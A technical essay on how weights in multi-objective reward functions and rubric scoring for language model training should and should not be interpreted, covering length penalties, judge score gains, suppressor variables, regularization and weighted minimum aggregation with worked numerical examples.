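| | Correct, GRPO | Overlong, GRPO | Correct, GDPO | Overlong, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length rewarded always | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

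With GDPO, the model was now more accurate than before training. The effect of the weights also became more predictable, with violations rising steadily under both methods as the length weight fell from 1.0 to 0.25.

Suppose the model solves a problem 10% of the time with a long answer and never with a short one. Under the original rewards and a length weight of 0.5, a long answer earns 0.1 on average and a short one earns 0.5 just for being short. Under the conditional reward, the short answer earns nothing because it is wrong, so the long one is better at any weight.

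In general, if all short answers are within the limit and all long ones exceed it, a short answer is now better when

accuracy of short answers × (1 + w) > accuracy of long answers

With a length weight of 1.0, shortening an answer is worth losing up to half of the model's accuracy on that problem. With a weight of 0.25, shortening is worth losing at most a fifth. On hard problems, where accuracy is already low, a fifth or a half of it is only a few percentage points. Each cut in the weight therefore changes the best policy on some problems, which fits the steady rise in violations.

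The length weight, w, now also affects how much correctness is worth. A correct short answer earns 1 + w and a wrong one earns nothing, so reducing w from 1.0 to 0.25 reduces the value of being correct in a short answer from 2.0 to 1.25. In a long answer, being correct is worth 1 regardless of w. No single number can therefore express how much correctness matters in this objective, even though its weights control the model better than those of the simple sum.

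### What a set of weights selects

Engineers have long used weighted sums to choose between designs, and they face the same difficulty. *Multi-objective Optimization* (2023) says the relative sizes of the weights generally reflect the relative importance of the objectives. But it adds that weights that seem satisfactory in advance may lead to an unacceptable solution, and the designer then has to choose new weights and start again.

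If we plot every model that training could produce, with accuracy on one axis and compliance with the length limit on the other, models with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope is set by the weights. Moving the line outwards raises the total, so the best model is the last point the line touches. Which model that is depends as much on the shape of the cloud of points as on the slope. If the cloud has a sharp corner, lines with very different slopes all touch it last there, much as length weights of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 led to nearly the same compliance.

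*An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) proves that, with two objectives, raising the relative weight on one never makes the best solution worse on that objective. The solution may not improve, though, and any improvement need not be proportional to the change in weight. The theorem assumes that the optimizer finds the exact best solution. Training a language model is far less precise, so small movements in the wrong direction, like some of those between 0.75 and 0.5, don't contradict the theorem.

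Some compromises are out of reach whatever the weights. *Multi-objective Optimization* cites Marler and Arora for the point that a weighted sum can't find solutions where the outer edge of the cloud bends inwards. Suppose training could produce these three models:

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.98 |

With a weight of 1 on accuracy, B beats A only if the weight on compliance is above 0.15, and beats C only if it is below about 0.11. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a designer who regards B as the ideal balance can't express this with any pair of weights. As the weight on compliance falls, the best choice changes from C to A at about 0.13. Using A for half of the prompts and C for the other half would be slightly more accurate than B and nearly as compliant. But the total for this mixture is halfway between the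 totals for A and C, so no weight ranks it above both.

If a designer tunes weights until the model behaves well, the final weights depend on what was easy for the model. Suppose a length weight of 0.25 gives the best balance for one model. A stronger model that can solve the same problems briefly may need a different weight to reach the same balance, even if the designer's priorities are the same.

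### Weights on a judge's scores

The judge in rubric-based training often gives each criterion a continuous score instead of a pass or fail. Fan and colleagues' experiments used the logarithm of the judge's probability of answering "Yes, it meets the criterion" minus the logarithm of its probability of answering "No", so confident judgements produce scores far from zero.

Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain as

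gain = average score of responses that meet the criterion − average score of responses that don't

Meeting a criterion raises a response's total, on average, by the criterion's weight times its gain. If one criterion has a weight of 3 and a gain of 10, and another has a weight of 1 and a gain of 30, meeting either adds 30. The designer's preference for the first criterion doesn't make it add more to the average total, because the difference in the judge's scores is three times as large for the second.

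Gains do vary this much across criteria. For one judge, Mistral-7B, the average gain was about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion one standard deviation above the average would count about two and a half times as much as a criterion one standard deviation below it.

Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain made the rankings less accurate in every test Fan and colleagues ran with continuous scores. They rescaled using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. They then measured how often the totals put a whole group of responses in the right order, where a response that meets more criteria should rank higher. With Mistral-7B as the judge on the PointRubric dataset, this share fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With another judge and dataset, it fell from 36.99% to 21.95%.

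The rescaling backfires because it also magnifies the judge's errors. Suppose the scores are typically off by 1 point on two criteria, one with a gain of 20 and the other with a gain of 2. Dividing by the gains leaves errors of 0.05 on the first and 0.5 on the second, so a typical error on the second is half the difference between meeting that criterion and failing it. A low gain is often a sign that the judge can't tell good responses from bad ones on that criterion, so counting it for less can be sensible even if it matters a lot.

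Unequal gains still cause mistakes. Mistral-7B's scores ordered a pair of responses correctly 99.00% of the time when the better response was ahead on the criteria with larger gains, but 86.44% of the time when the worse response was. Fan and colleagues improved the rankings by clipping extreme scores while keeping the gains unequal, which raised the share of correctly ordered groups to 77.22%. Clipping also helped in training. With all criteria weighted equally, a model trained on the clipped scores reached 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for one trained on the original scores.

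### Why learned weights predict better

Fan and colleagues next compared three sets of weights: equal weights, PointRubric's official importance weights, and weights from a small neural network trained to reproduce the correct ranking. They tested each set with two judges and five ways of combining the scores, ten settings in all. Compared with equal weights, the learned weights improved the ranking in nine settings and made it slightly worse in one. The official weights improved it in four, made no difference in two and made it worse in four.

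Most of these changes were small, and the four declines with the official weights were all under one percentage point. But a response's true rank in PointRubric depends on its total under those same weights, which are 3 for hard requirements and 1 for softer ones. The official weights were therefore, by definition, correct about how much each criterion mattered. They still ranked responses less accurately than equal weights in four of the ten settings, because they multiplied a judge's scores instead of the true verdicts.

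Suppose a hard requirement has a gain of 10 and a soft one has a gain of 30. For them to count 3 to 1 in the total, the weights on the judge's scores must be 9 to 1. Reading that ratio as importance would overstate the hard requirement's relative importance threefold. If the judge is also unreliable about the hard requirement, the ratio that ranks responses best may be well below 9 to 1, or may even give the soft requirement more weight.

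A learned weight combines all of these effects. The network in the experiment sets the weights for each prompt using the judge's scores, so it can give the same kind of criterion different weights on different prompts. This can help correct for a judge whose scores vary too little on one criterion and are inconsistent on another. A developer who replaced the judge might need new weights even if nobody's view of the criteria's importance had changed. Better predictions are a good reason to use learned weights, but they aren't evidence that the weights measure importance, since the known importance weights often predicted worse in this experiment.

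### Overlapping criteria

All these calculations treat each criterion as a separate property of a response, but the criteria in a rubric often overlap. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one response explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours, while a less informative one makes a recommendation. The recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria, so with equal weights the second response gets credit for it three times and scores higher.

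Each of those criteria may have a reasonable weight, but the weight of the property they share is the sum of all three, which the rubric doesn't show. A rubric writer who splits one requirement into several similar ones makes it count for more without changing any weight.

Asking which criteria are more important only partly solves this. In Yang and colleagues' pairwise comparisons, the language model can answer that neither criterion is more important, for example because the two overlap. Overlapping criteria then get equal weights, just as unrelated and equally important ones would. Suppose a rubric has three versions of "makes a recommendation", plus one criterion for explaining benefits and one for explaining drawbacks. If the language model rates each explanation as more important than each version of the recommendation, and the method treats "more important" as a ratio of 2 to 1, each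 explanation gets 2/7 of the weight and each version of the recommendation gets 1/7. The more informative response now scores higher, 4/7 to 3/7. But the three versions of the recommendation together still get more weight than either explanation, even though the model rated the recommendation as less important in every comparison with an explanation.

Designers sometimes build in the overlap on purpose, to give a model credit for partial progress. In their programming experiments, Hu and colleagues give a weight of 0.05 to valid syntax, 0.05 to successful compilation, 0.25 to running without errors and 0.60 to passing all the tests. Each step requires the one before it, so a program that runs but fails a test earns 0.35 more from these rewards than one with a syntax error, although the weight on running is 0.25. A program that passes every test earns 0.95 more than one with a syntax error,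 but only 0.60 more than one that runs and fails a test.

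## Correlated attributes, missing attributes and regularization

When a researcher fits weights to ratings or choices, the weight on an attribute such as length measures what length adds to the prediction once the other attributes are in the formula. The weight therefore depends on which other attributes are included and how they vary with length. An attribute the raters never cared about can get a large weight, and penalties used to stabilise the fit can change how the attributes rank by weight.

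### Weights that cancel noise

The simplest example comes from brain research. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two sensors. The first picks up a brain signal mixed with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The best weights for recovering the signal are 1 and −1, because x₁ − x₂ = signal. The weights are equally large, although x₂ alone contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call an attribute like x₂ a suppressor.

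The same thing can happen with AI responses. Suppose an automated judge scores correctness but gives extra points for a confident tone, while people choosing between the responses care only about correctness. If confident answers are right no more often than hesitant ones, a regression of their choices on the judge's score and tone will give confidence a negative weight, which cancels the extra points. Someone who reads the weights as importance would wrongly conclude that people dislike confidence.

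Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) work out the general case in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. If x₁ = a × signal + b × noise and x₂ = c × noise, the best weights for recovering the signal are 1/a and −b/(ac). A suppressor that contains little of the noise needs a large weight to cancel it, so with a = b = 1 and c = 0.1, the weights are 1 and −10. They give the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees the weight on sex might wrongly infer that one sex is at greater risk.

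In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, x₁ averages 1.5 under one experimental condition and −1.5 under the other, while x₂ averages 0 under both. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for x₁ and 0.04 for x₂. Within each condition, x₂ tends to fall when x₁ rises, so it helps correct the noise in x₁. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, and its output correlates with the condition at 0.92.

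Units explain part of that result. The scores on x₂ have a much smaller spread than those on x₁, and per standard deviation the weight on x₂ is less than half the weight on x₁ (0.77 against 1.81). But standardizing the attributes doesn't reduce the suppressor's weight to zero.

### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into what they call a pattern, which shows how strongly each attribute reflects the total. For a single weighted sum, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each attribute with that sum:

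pattern of xᵢ ∝ Cov(xᵢ, total)

In the example, x₁ has a variance of 3.27 across both conditions, x₂ has one of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. With weights of 1 and 2, the covariances with the total are

x₁: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

x₂: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The pattern correctly shows that only x₁ differs between the conditions. Stanley and Wang's effective weight is an attribute's covariance with the total, multiplied by the attribute's weight and divided by the variance of the total. It is also zero for x₂, because x₂'s covariance with the total is zero. Weights and patterns are proportional only if the attributes are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

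Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from 64 sensors, with a signal that was weak compared with the noise. The weights from an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, while the patterns they calculated from fitted weights reached 0.96 to 0.99. The weights were also large in one corner of the sensor grid that contained no signal. These misleading weights recurred in new datasets and would have passed tests of statistical significance, so a weight can be reproducible even when its attribute is uninformative.

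Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, reply that such cases are unusual. They took recordings from electrodes in a resting patient's brain, divided the recordings at random into two fake conditions, and added an artificial signal to one condition. They varied the strength of the signal and the number of electrodes that carried it, from 2 to all 38. Uninformative electrodes got high weights mainly when the signal was weak, and in most settings they were unlikely to be among the ten with the highest weights. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes be a reliable guide to the signal.

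This result is partly automatic, because when most of the 38 electrodes carry the signal, few uninformative ones are left to rank highly. They estimate that only 2% to 20% of electrodes respond to a given condition in real recordings. They also didn't vary the noise correlations between electrodes that create suppressors, and they say it isn't easy to know which of their settings a real problem resembles. Their experiment does suggest that the attribute with the largest weight is usually informative when the signal is strong.

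Patterns aren't simply better weights, because they answer a different question. Wilming and colleagues argue that an attribute should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. In the running example, correctness has a standard deviation of 1 point and length has one of 100 words. If their correlation is 0.5, the covariance of length with the total is

0.4 × 50 − 0.002 × 10,000 = 0

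Long responses then score the same as short ones on average, so Wilming and colleagues' criterion would exclude length, assuming the scores are normally distributed. But the objective still subtracts 0.002 per word, so a writer deciding whether to cut 200 words needs the weight rather than the pattern.

Like the correlation ratio, a pattern can make an attribute look important when it has no effect of its own. So neither the weight nor the pattern can distinguish a suppressor from a real penalty, but an experiment that changes only the length can.

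### Attributes missing from the formula

A fitted weight can also absorb the effect of an attribute that nobody measured. Suppose the true total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, but the researcher has data only on x₁. Least squares then gives

fitted weight = Cov(x₁, total) / V(x₁) = w₁ + w₂ × Cov(x₁, x₂) / V(x₁)

The last term is the bias, which equals the weight of the missing attribute times the amount by which that attribute tends to rise when x₁ rises by one unit. It is zero only if the missing attribute has no effect or is uncorrelated with x₁.

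With a correlation of 0.75 between correctness and length, their covariance is 75. If the researcher leaves out correctness, the weight on length is

−0.002 + 0.4 × 75 / 10,000 = +0.001

People who dislike long responses now appear to like them, because each extra 100 words tends to come with 0.75 points of correctness. If the researcher leaves out length instead, the weight on correctness falls from 0.4 to 0.25. (These figures are exact for least squares. In a logistic regression, the missing attribute also adds randomness, which shrinks all the other weights.)

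*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives a recent example. Six judges graded answers by two AI models against a rubric. Within a question, longer answers got higher scores, with typical rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. But the two models had almost the same average scores, 0.875 and 0.868, even though their answers averaged about 230 and 520 characters respectively. The paper's explanation is that answers covering more of the rubric's criteria are both longer and better. A regression that included length but not coverage would credit length for the higher scores.

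The models differ in more than length, so the comparison between them isn't conclusive. A small bonus for length could have made up for slightly weaker content in the longer answers. The same ambiguity affects data from ordinary users, such as the PRISM conversations, where *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length had the strongest association with ratings.

Including every available attribute doesn't make the weights measure importance either. If a model covers more criteria by writing more, and the formula includes coverage, the weight on coverage will include most of the benefit of the extra length. The weight on length then describes the value of extra words that add no coverage, which is only one of the things a developer might want to know.

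### Negative weights on verbosity

Both suppression and missing attributes complicate the reading of a published set of weights. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe reward models from NVIDIA that predict human ratings of five attributes, each from 0 to 4. To turn the five predictions into one score, they used these weights:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
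|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model (340 billion parameters), on a benchmark | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| Smaller model (70 billion), on the same benchmark | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.4 |
| Smaller model, for training other models | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the human ratings | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The paper prints the first weight as "0, 3", presumably a typo for 0.3. The model card for NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM* recommends the second row to anyone who wants a single score.

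The negative weights came from a search for the values that performed best on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores a chosen response above a rejected one. They don't show that people penalize verbosity about half as heavily as they reward correctness. In the human ratings, verbosity correlates at +0.06 with helpfulness, so raters found wordier responses very slightly more helpful, if anything.

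Verbosity may have a negative weight because the benchmark's labels favour brevity when two responses are otherwise equal. Suppression could also make the weight negative. If each extra point of verbosity raised the smaller model's predictions of helpfulness and correctness by 0.28 without any real improvement, the total would rise by (0.65 + 0.8) × 0.28 ≈ 0.4, and a weight of −0.4 on verbosity would just cancel that error. A missing attribute could also explain the sign, for example if the rejected responses contain more padding or evasion that none of the five ratings captures.

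The published weights don't show which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues do say that predicting verbosity separately helps a model distinguish it from quality, which fits suppression. NVIDIA defines verbosity as the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for, so the penalty doesn't depend only on word count.

The third row gives further reason to doubt that the negative weight on verbosity reflects a fixed preference. Wang and colleagues report that the weights in that row, which include 0 for verbosity, best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. The same model and benchmark therefore led to verbosity weights of both −0.4 and 0. Zhang and colleagues use a plain average of the same five attributes, which gives verbosity a positive weight.

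The weights on helpfulness are also hard to interpret because human ratings of helpfulness and correctness are highly correlated (0.943). Moving weight from one to the other barely changes how responses rank, so a search can settle on very different splits. The ratio of the helpfulness weight to the correctness weight is 0.81 in the smaller model and 0.41 in the larger one, while the other ratios are similar across the two models. This difference needn't mean that helpfulness is more important for the smaller model.

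Even without an explicit list of weights, reward models can differ in whether an attribute raises or lowers the score. *reward-lens* (2026) measured how strengthening the internal activity associated with verbosity changed the score. The score rose in Skywork, which produces a single score, and fell very slightly in ArmoRM, which combines scores for several attributes. NVIDIA's later model, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, returns one score, so it has no attribute weights to read.

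### Weights on 87 attributes

In *JudgeProfile* (September 2026), Cao, Liu and colleagues fitted a much larger set of weights. They had 21 language models judge about 50,000 pairs of responses. Each judge made an overall choice and picked which response had more of each of 87 attributes. The researchers asked every attribute question twice, swapping the order of the responses, and recorded a difference only when the two answers agreed. They then fitted a logistic regression to each judge's overall choices and used the absolute size of each weight as the measure of that attribute's importance.

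The table shows averages over 19 judges, after dividing each judge's weights by their average size. In the first column, the regression used the judge's own answers about the attributes. In the second, it used the majority answers of all 19.

| | Weight, own answers | Weight, majority answers | Pairs with a recorded difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | −5.71 | −2.54 | 13% |
| Final-answer correctness | 4.29 | 3.26 | 37% |
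| Strategy quality | 3.20 | 3.88 | 58% |
| Calibration | 1.92 | 3.26 | 40% |

Harmfulness has the largest of the four weights in the first column and the smallest in the second, even though the judges' choices are the same and only the measurements of the attributes have changed. Also, few pairs differ in harmfulness. Multiplying each weight in the first column by its attribute's spread (roughly the square root of the share in the last column) puts correctness first at 2.6, followed by strategy quality at 2.4 and harmfulness at 2.1.

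Cao and colleagues found that a judge's weights hardly changed when fitted to different halves of the data, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99. This is good evidence that judges differ in some stable way. This stability doesn't rule out suppression, because the misleading weights in Haufe and colleagues' simulation were also stable. Cao and colleagues also note that correlated attributes and regularization affect the coefficients.

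The weights also depend on the source of the pairs. The preferred response was the more verbose one 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another. The paper reporting these figures attributes such reversals both to what the labels reward and to how each dataset's creators built the pairs.

### How a penalty shrinks weights

Regularization adds a penalty for large weights, which stops a fit from following the accidents of a small dataset too closely. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the weights. It minimizes

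½ × average squared error + ½λ × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the attributes are uncorrelated, each weight has its own separate solution. For an attribute with standard deviation s, setting the derivative to zero gives

ŵ × s² − Cov(x, y) + λ × ŵ = 0

Here ŵ is the fitted weight and y is the rating to predict. Since Cov(x, y) is the true weight w times s², the solution is

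ŵ = w × s² / (s² + λ)

When λ = 0.1, an attribute with a standard deviation of 1 keeps 91% of its weight (1/1.1), while one with a standard deviation of 0.1 keeps 9% (0.01/0.11).

With regularization, changing an attribute's unit changes the predictions as well as the weight, whereas in an ordinary fit it changes only the weight. In the running example, with uncorrelated attributes and λ = 0.1, correctness keeps 91% of its weight, which falls to 0.364. If the researcher records length in words, its standard deviation is 100 and its weight stays at −0.002 per word. If the researcher records it in thousands of words, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the weight shrinks from −2.0 to −0.18 per thousand words.

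The two fits use the same data and differ only in where the researcher put a decimal point, but one point of correctness offsets about 180 words in the first fit and 2,000 in the second. For a response that is one point more correct but 500 words longer than its rival, the first fit predicts a lower rating (0.364 − 1.0 = −0.64) and the second a higher one (0.364 − 0.09 = +0.27).

A ridge penalty shrinks weights by different proportions when attributes have different scales, so researchers usually convert the attributes to z-scores first. Every uncorrelated attribute then keeps the same share of its unpenalized weight, 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty strength, and the order of these weights stays the same.

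With correlated attributes, ridge also changes the balance between weights. In the example with x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise, if the signal and noise each have a variance of 1, the ridge weights are proportional to 1 + λ and −1. The weights are equal in magnitude with no penalty, but the suppressor x₂ has half the weight of x₁ at λ = 1 and a tenth at λ = 9. A very strong penalty makes the weights proportional to each attribute's covariance with the target, which is the pattern.

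This probably explains why penalties helped in Haufe and colleagues' simulation, where a ridge penalty raised the correlation between the weights and the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76. But the correlation was 0.96 or more for patterns they calculated from the same weights, and they conclude that regularization doesn't make weights interpretable. A ridge weight lies somewhere between a trade-off weight and a simple association. Where it lies depends on λ, which researchers normally choose to make predictions accurate.

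### Rare pass-fail attributes

Most rubric criteria are pass-fail attributes. If a share q of responses pass, such an attribute has variance q − q², which is largest when half pass and small when almost all or almost none do. Larsson and Wallin (2025) show in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* that the penalty therefore treats common and rare attributes differently.

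They also study the lasso, which penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares. With uncorrelated attributes, it subtracts λ/s² from the size of each weight and sets the weight to zero if nothing is left. For scores of 0 and 1, the two penalties have these effects:

| Share of responses that pass | Variance | Share of weight kept by ridge, λ = 0.1 | Amount subtracted by lasso, λ = 0.01 |
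|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 71% | 0.04 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 47% | 0.11 |
| 2% or 98% | 0.02 | 16% | 0.51 |

Suppose a pass/fail criterion has a true weight of 0.5. If half of the responses passed, the lasso would keep nearly all of that weight. If only 2% passed, the lasso would set the weight to zero, even though passing is worth just as much. Min-max scaling doesn't help, because the scores already run from 0 to 1.

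Larsson and Wallin prove that dividing each attribute by its standard deviation removes the disadvantage to rare criteria under ridge, while the lasso requires dividing by the variance. The usual z-scores therefore still put rare criteria at a disadvantage under the lasso. Both corrections make the estimates noisier. When a method combines the two penalties, rescaling the attributes can't remove the disadvantage, and the researcher has to adjust the penalties instead.

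Scaling can determine which attributes appear to matter at all. Larsson and Wallin fitted the lasso to four real datasets twice, once after standardizing the attributes and once after dividing each by its largest absolute value, and converted the weights back to the original units. In a dataset on chemical compounds, the five attributes with the largest weights under the first scaling all got zero weight under the second. In another dataset, three attributes that each had a weight of 1.8 under the first scaling got weights of 0, 0.78 and 0.63 under the second.

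### Duplicate attributes

Suppose a formula contains the same attribute under two names, perhaps "detailed" and "thorough", so the two scores are always identical. If their total effect is 1.0, weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 5 and −4 all predict equally well.

Ridge splits the effect equally, because 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 is the smallest possible sum of squares. The lasso leaves the split undetermined, since 1 + 0, 0.7 + 0.3 and 0.5 + 0.5 all have the same total size, and the result depends on the software. (Both penalties also shrink the total a little.)

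If we add a third attribute with an effect of 0.7, ridge gives weights of about 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. The third attribute then looks most important, although the duplicated one has a larger effect. With the lasso, either the third attribute or one of the duplicates could get the largest weight. Deleting one duplicate would restore the correct order without changing the predictions much.

Real attributes are rarely exact copies, but near-copies have much the same effect. The 87 attributes in Cao and colleagues' study include detail level, depth, explanatory depth, elaboration, breadth, specificity and informativeness. If a judge values detail in general, a ridge fit can spread the weight for that preference over all seven, so each looks less important than an attribute with no near-copies, such as humour.

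This matters for one of their experiments, which used the six attributes with the largest absolute weights as rubric criteria. That rule could miss a quality that many attributes share. Summing the weights of near-duplicate attributes before ranking them would help, but someone has to decide which attributes to group.

### Choices that the attributes predict perfectly

A penalty can also determine the overall size of the weights. In a Bradley-Terry model, suppose some set of weights gives the chosen response the higher total in every pair. Statisticians call such data separable. Doubling those weights doubles every difference D, which makes every recorded choice more probable. Each further doubling improves the fit again, so without a penalty no finite weights fit best.

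Suppose there is one attribute, correctness, and the chosen response is always exactly one point better. A weight of 1 gives each choice a probability of 73%, a weight of 2 gives 88% and a weight of 4 gives 98%. With a ridge penalty on the average loss, the best weight solves

1 / (1 + e^w) = λ × w

The fitted weight is 1.6 for λ = 0.1, 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001. All three weights predict the same winners, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't change any of the weights. Early stopping has a similar effect. Training starts with weights near zero and increases them at each step, so their final size depends on when the researcher stops.

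With a ridge penalty, the choice of units can determine which attribute contributes more to D. Suppose the chosen response is always one point more correct and 100 words shorter. Ridge makes each weight proportional to the difference in its attribute, so each attribute's contribution to D is proportional to the square of that difference. If the researcher records length in words, length contributes 10,000 times as much as correctness. If the researcher records it in thousands of words, the difference in length is 0.1, and correctness contributes 100 times as much as length.

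In the pairs that Cao and colleagues took from RM-Bench, the way they sampled styles made length and heavy formatting strongly associated with the rejected response. After they refitted the weights to the labels, several judges agreed with the labels almost perfectly. Large negative weights on verbosity in such a fit would describe how the researchers selected the pairs.

Small datasets are often separable simply because there are so many attributes. Cao and colleagues also fitted their 87 weights to as few as 32 labelled pairs from each source. With more weights than pairs, some combination almost always gets every pair right, so the labels alone can't determine the weights. For three of the four judges tested, the fits still predicted new labels better than fine-tuning on 256 pairs per source did.

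Separable data can also come from a person who weighs the attributes the same way every time, without error. Such a person has a temperature of zero, so the weights divided by the temperature are infinite. Their choices can still reveal a trade-off rate if the pairs include conflicts between attributes. If they accept 190 extra words for one more point of correctness but refuse 210, any weights that predict both choices must make a point worth between 190 and 210 words.

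## Minimum and maximum aggregation: when the data cannot fix the weights

A person may accept 190 extra words for one more point of correctness but refuse other trades altogether. If a response recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, neither clear writing nor good formatting should make up for it. Designers who want one serious failure to be enough for a low score can score a response by its weakest attribute, much as RVPO does with its soft minimum. The weights in such a rule work differently from the weights in a sum, and the data often don't determine them.

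### Scoring by the weakest attribute

The weighted minimum multiplies each score by its weight and keeps only the lowest result:

U(x) = min(w₁x₁, w₂x₂, …, wₙxₙ)

Suppose safety and helpfulness are each scored from 0 to 10 and both have a weight of 1. Response A scores 1 for safety and 10 for helpfulness, while response B scores 5 for each. A wins under a sum, by 11 to 10, but B wins under the minimum, by 5 to 1. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) compares rules like the minimum to a logical "and", because the overall score can be high only if every individual score is high.

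Under minimum aggregation, only the lowest term affects the total. For response A, an extra point of safety adds one point to the total, while a change in helpfulness has no effect unless helpfulness falls below 1. No gain in helpfulness can compensate for a loss of safety, so the rate for that trade-off is undefined. The rate for the reverse trade-off is zero, because a lost point of helpfulness requires no compensation. Response B has two equal terms, so a loss on either attribute lowers the total and no gain on the other can restore it.

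The ratio of the weights still has a meaning, but it compares score levels instead of gains. With a weight of 1 on safety and 0.5 on helpfulness, a safety score of 3 and a helpfulness score of 6 limit the total equally, since both terms equal 3. If helpfulness then drops to 5, its term falls to 2.5 and sets the total.

### Weights with only a lower or upper bound

Suppose a researcher knows that an evaluator uses a weighted minimum of two attributes and that w₁ = 1. In the data, x₁ runs from 0 to 4 and x₂ runs from 5 to 10. When w₂ = 0.8, the second term, w₂x₂, is at least 4, which is the highest value of x₁. The weighted minimum therefore equals x₁ for every option, as it would if w₂ were 8 or 8,000. If w₂ were 0.7, an option with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 5 would score 3.5 instead of 4, so the data could rule that value out. The data therefore give only a lower bound on w₂.

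The bound is even lower if no option has both a high x₁ and a low x₂. Any w₂ fits as long as w₂x₂ is at least x₁ for every option, so the bound is the largest value of x₁/x₂ in the data. If that value is 0.6, a weight of 0.6 fits as well as a weight of 8,000. In a weighted sum, the same data would normally fix w₂, because x₂ varies and doesn't move in step with x₁.

A fitting program will still return a value for w₂, even though changing w₂ above the bound has no effect on the fit. A program that starts at w₂ = 5 may stay there, while a small penalty on large weights would pull the estimate down to about 0.8. One analyst could report that x₂ is five times as important as x₁, and another that it is slightly less important, although their models make identical predictions. x₂ has no influence in these data, but the evaluator may still care about it a great deal, as passengers care about airline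 safety, and would give a total of 0 to any option with x₂ = 0.

Some coefficients stay undetermined even when the researcher knows the total for every possible option. In the formula max(x₁, min(x₁, x₂)), the second term can never exceed the first, so capping the second term at any value would change nothing. In *On Sugeno Integral as an Aggregation Function*, Marichal studies formulas that combine minima and maxima this way, with a coefficient that caps each term. He proves that each coefficient either is unique or can take any value in an interval. He calls the coefficients weights for convenience, but writes that they are "not really weights, but rather thresholds or aspiration degrees".

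The same problem arises with the weighted maximum, max(w₁x₁, …, wₙxₙ), which suits a monitor that scores a response on several hazards and blocks it if any one is severe. With the same ranges as before and weights of 1, the second term is always at least 5 and the first is at most 4, so the total is always x₂. The data now fix w₂ but not w₁. Any w₁ from 0 to 1.25 gives the same totals, because 1.25 × 4 = 5, so the data give an upper bound instead of a lower one.

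### When a larger weight counts for less

Suppose a response scores 2 for safety and 5 for helpfulness, and both weights are 1, so its weighted minimum is 2. A developer who worries about safety triples the safety weight. The weighted scores are now 6 and 5, so the minimum rises to 5, which is the helpfulness score. A larger weight makes an attribute less likely to have the lowest weighted score, so the developer should have lowered the weight on safety.

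Prade and Dubois (1986), in *Weighted minimum and maximum operations in fuzzy set theory*, introduced a formula in which the weights work the other way. For scores from 0 to 1, it is

U(x) = min over i of max(1 − wᵢ, xᵢ)

The quantity 1 − wᵢ is a floor under the attribute's score. An attribute with a weight of 1 has a floor of 0, so its score counts in full. An attribute with a weight of 0 has a floor of 1 and can never lower the total. If a response scores 0.2 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, weights of 1 on safety and 0.3 on helpfulness give min(0.2, 0.7) = 0.2. Swapping the weights gives min(0.7, 0.5) = 0.5. A larger weight now makes an attribute more likely to decide the total.

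These weights are closer to what people mean by importance. If every other attribute is perfect, moving an attribute with a weight of 0.6 from its worst level to its best raises the total from 0.4 to 1, so its swing equals its weight. But if another attribute has a weight of 1 and a score of 0.3, the total can't exceed 0.3, and the first attribute has no effect at any level. The data can also leave the weights undetermined. If no response scores below 0.6 on an attribute, any weight from 0.4 to 1 on that attribute gives the same totals.

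The name "weighted minimum" covers both formulas. *Aggregation functions on n-dimensional ordered vectors equipped with an admissible order* (2021) uses it for the version that multiplies scores by weights. In his 2009 chapter, Marichal uses it for a third version, which is the floor formula with wᵢ in place of 1 − wᵢ. For scores from 0 to 1, the three compare as follows:

| Term for each attribute | With a weight of 0 | With a weight of 1 | A larger weight makes the attribute |
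|---|---|---|---|
| wᵢxᵢ | The total is always 0 | The score counts in full | Less likely to decide |
| max(1 − wᵢ, xᵢ) | The attribute never lowers the total | The score counts in full | More likely to decide |
| max(wᵢ, xᵢ) | The score counts in full | The attribute never lowers the total | Less likely to decide |

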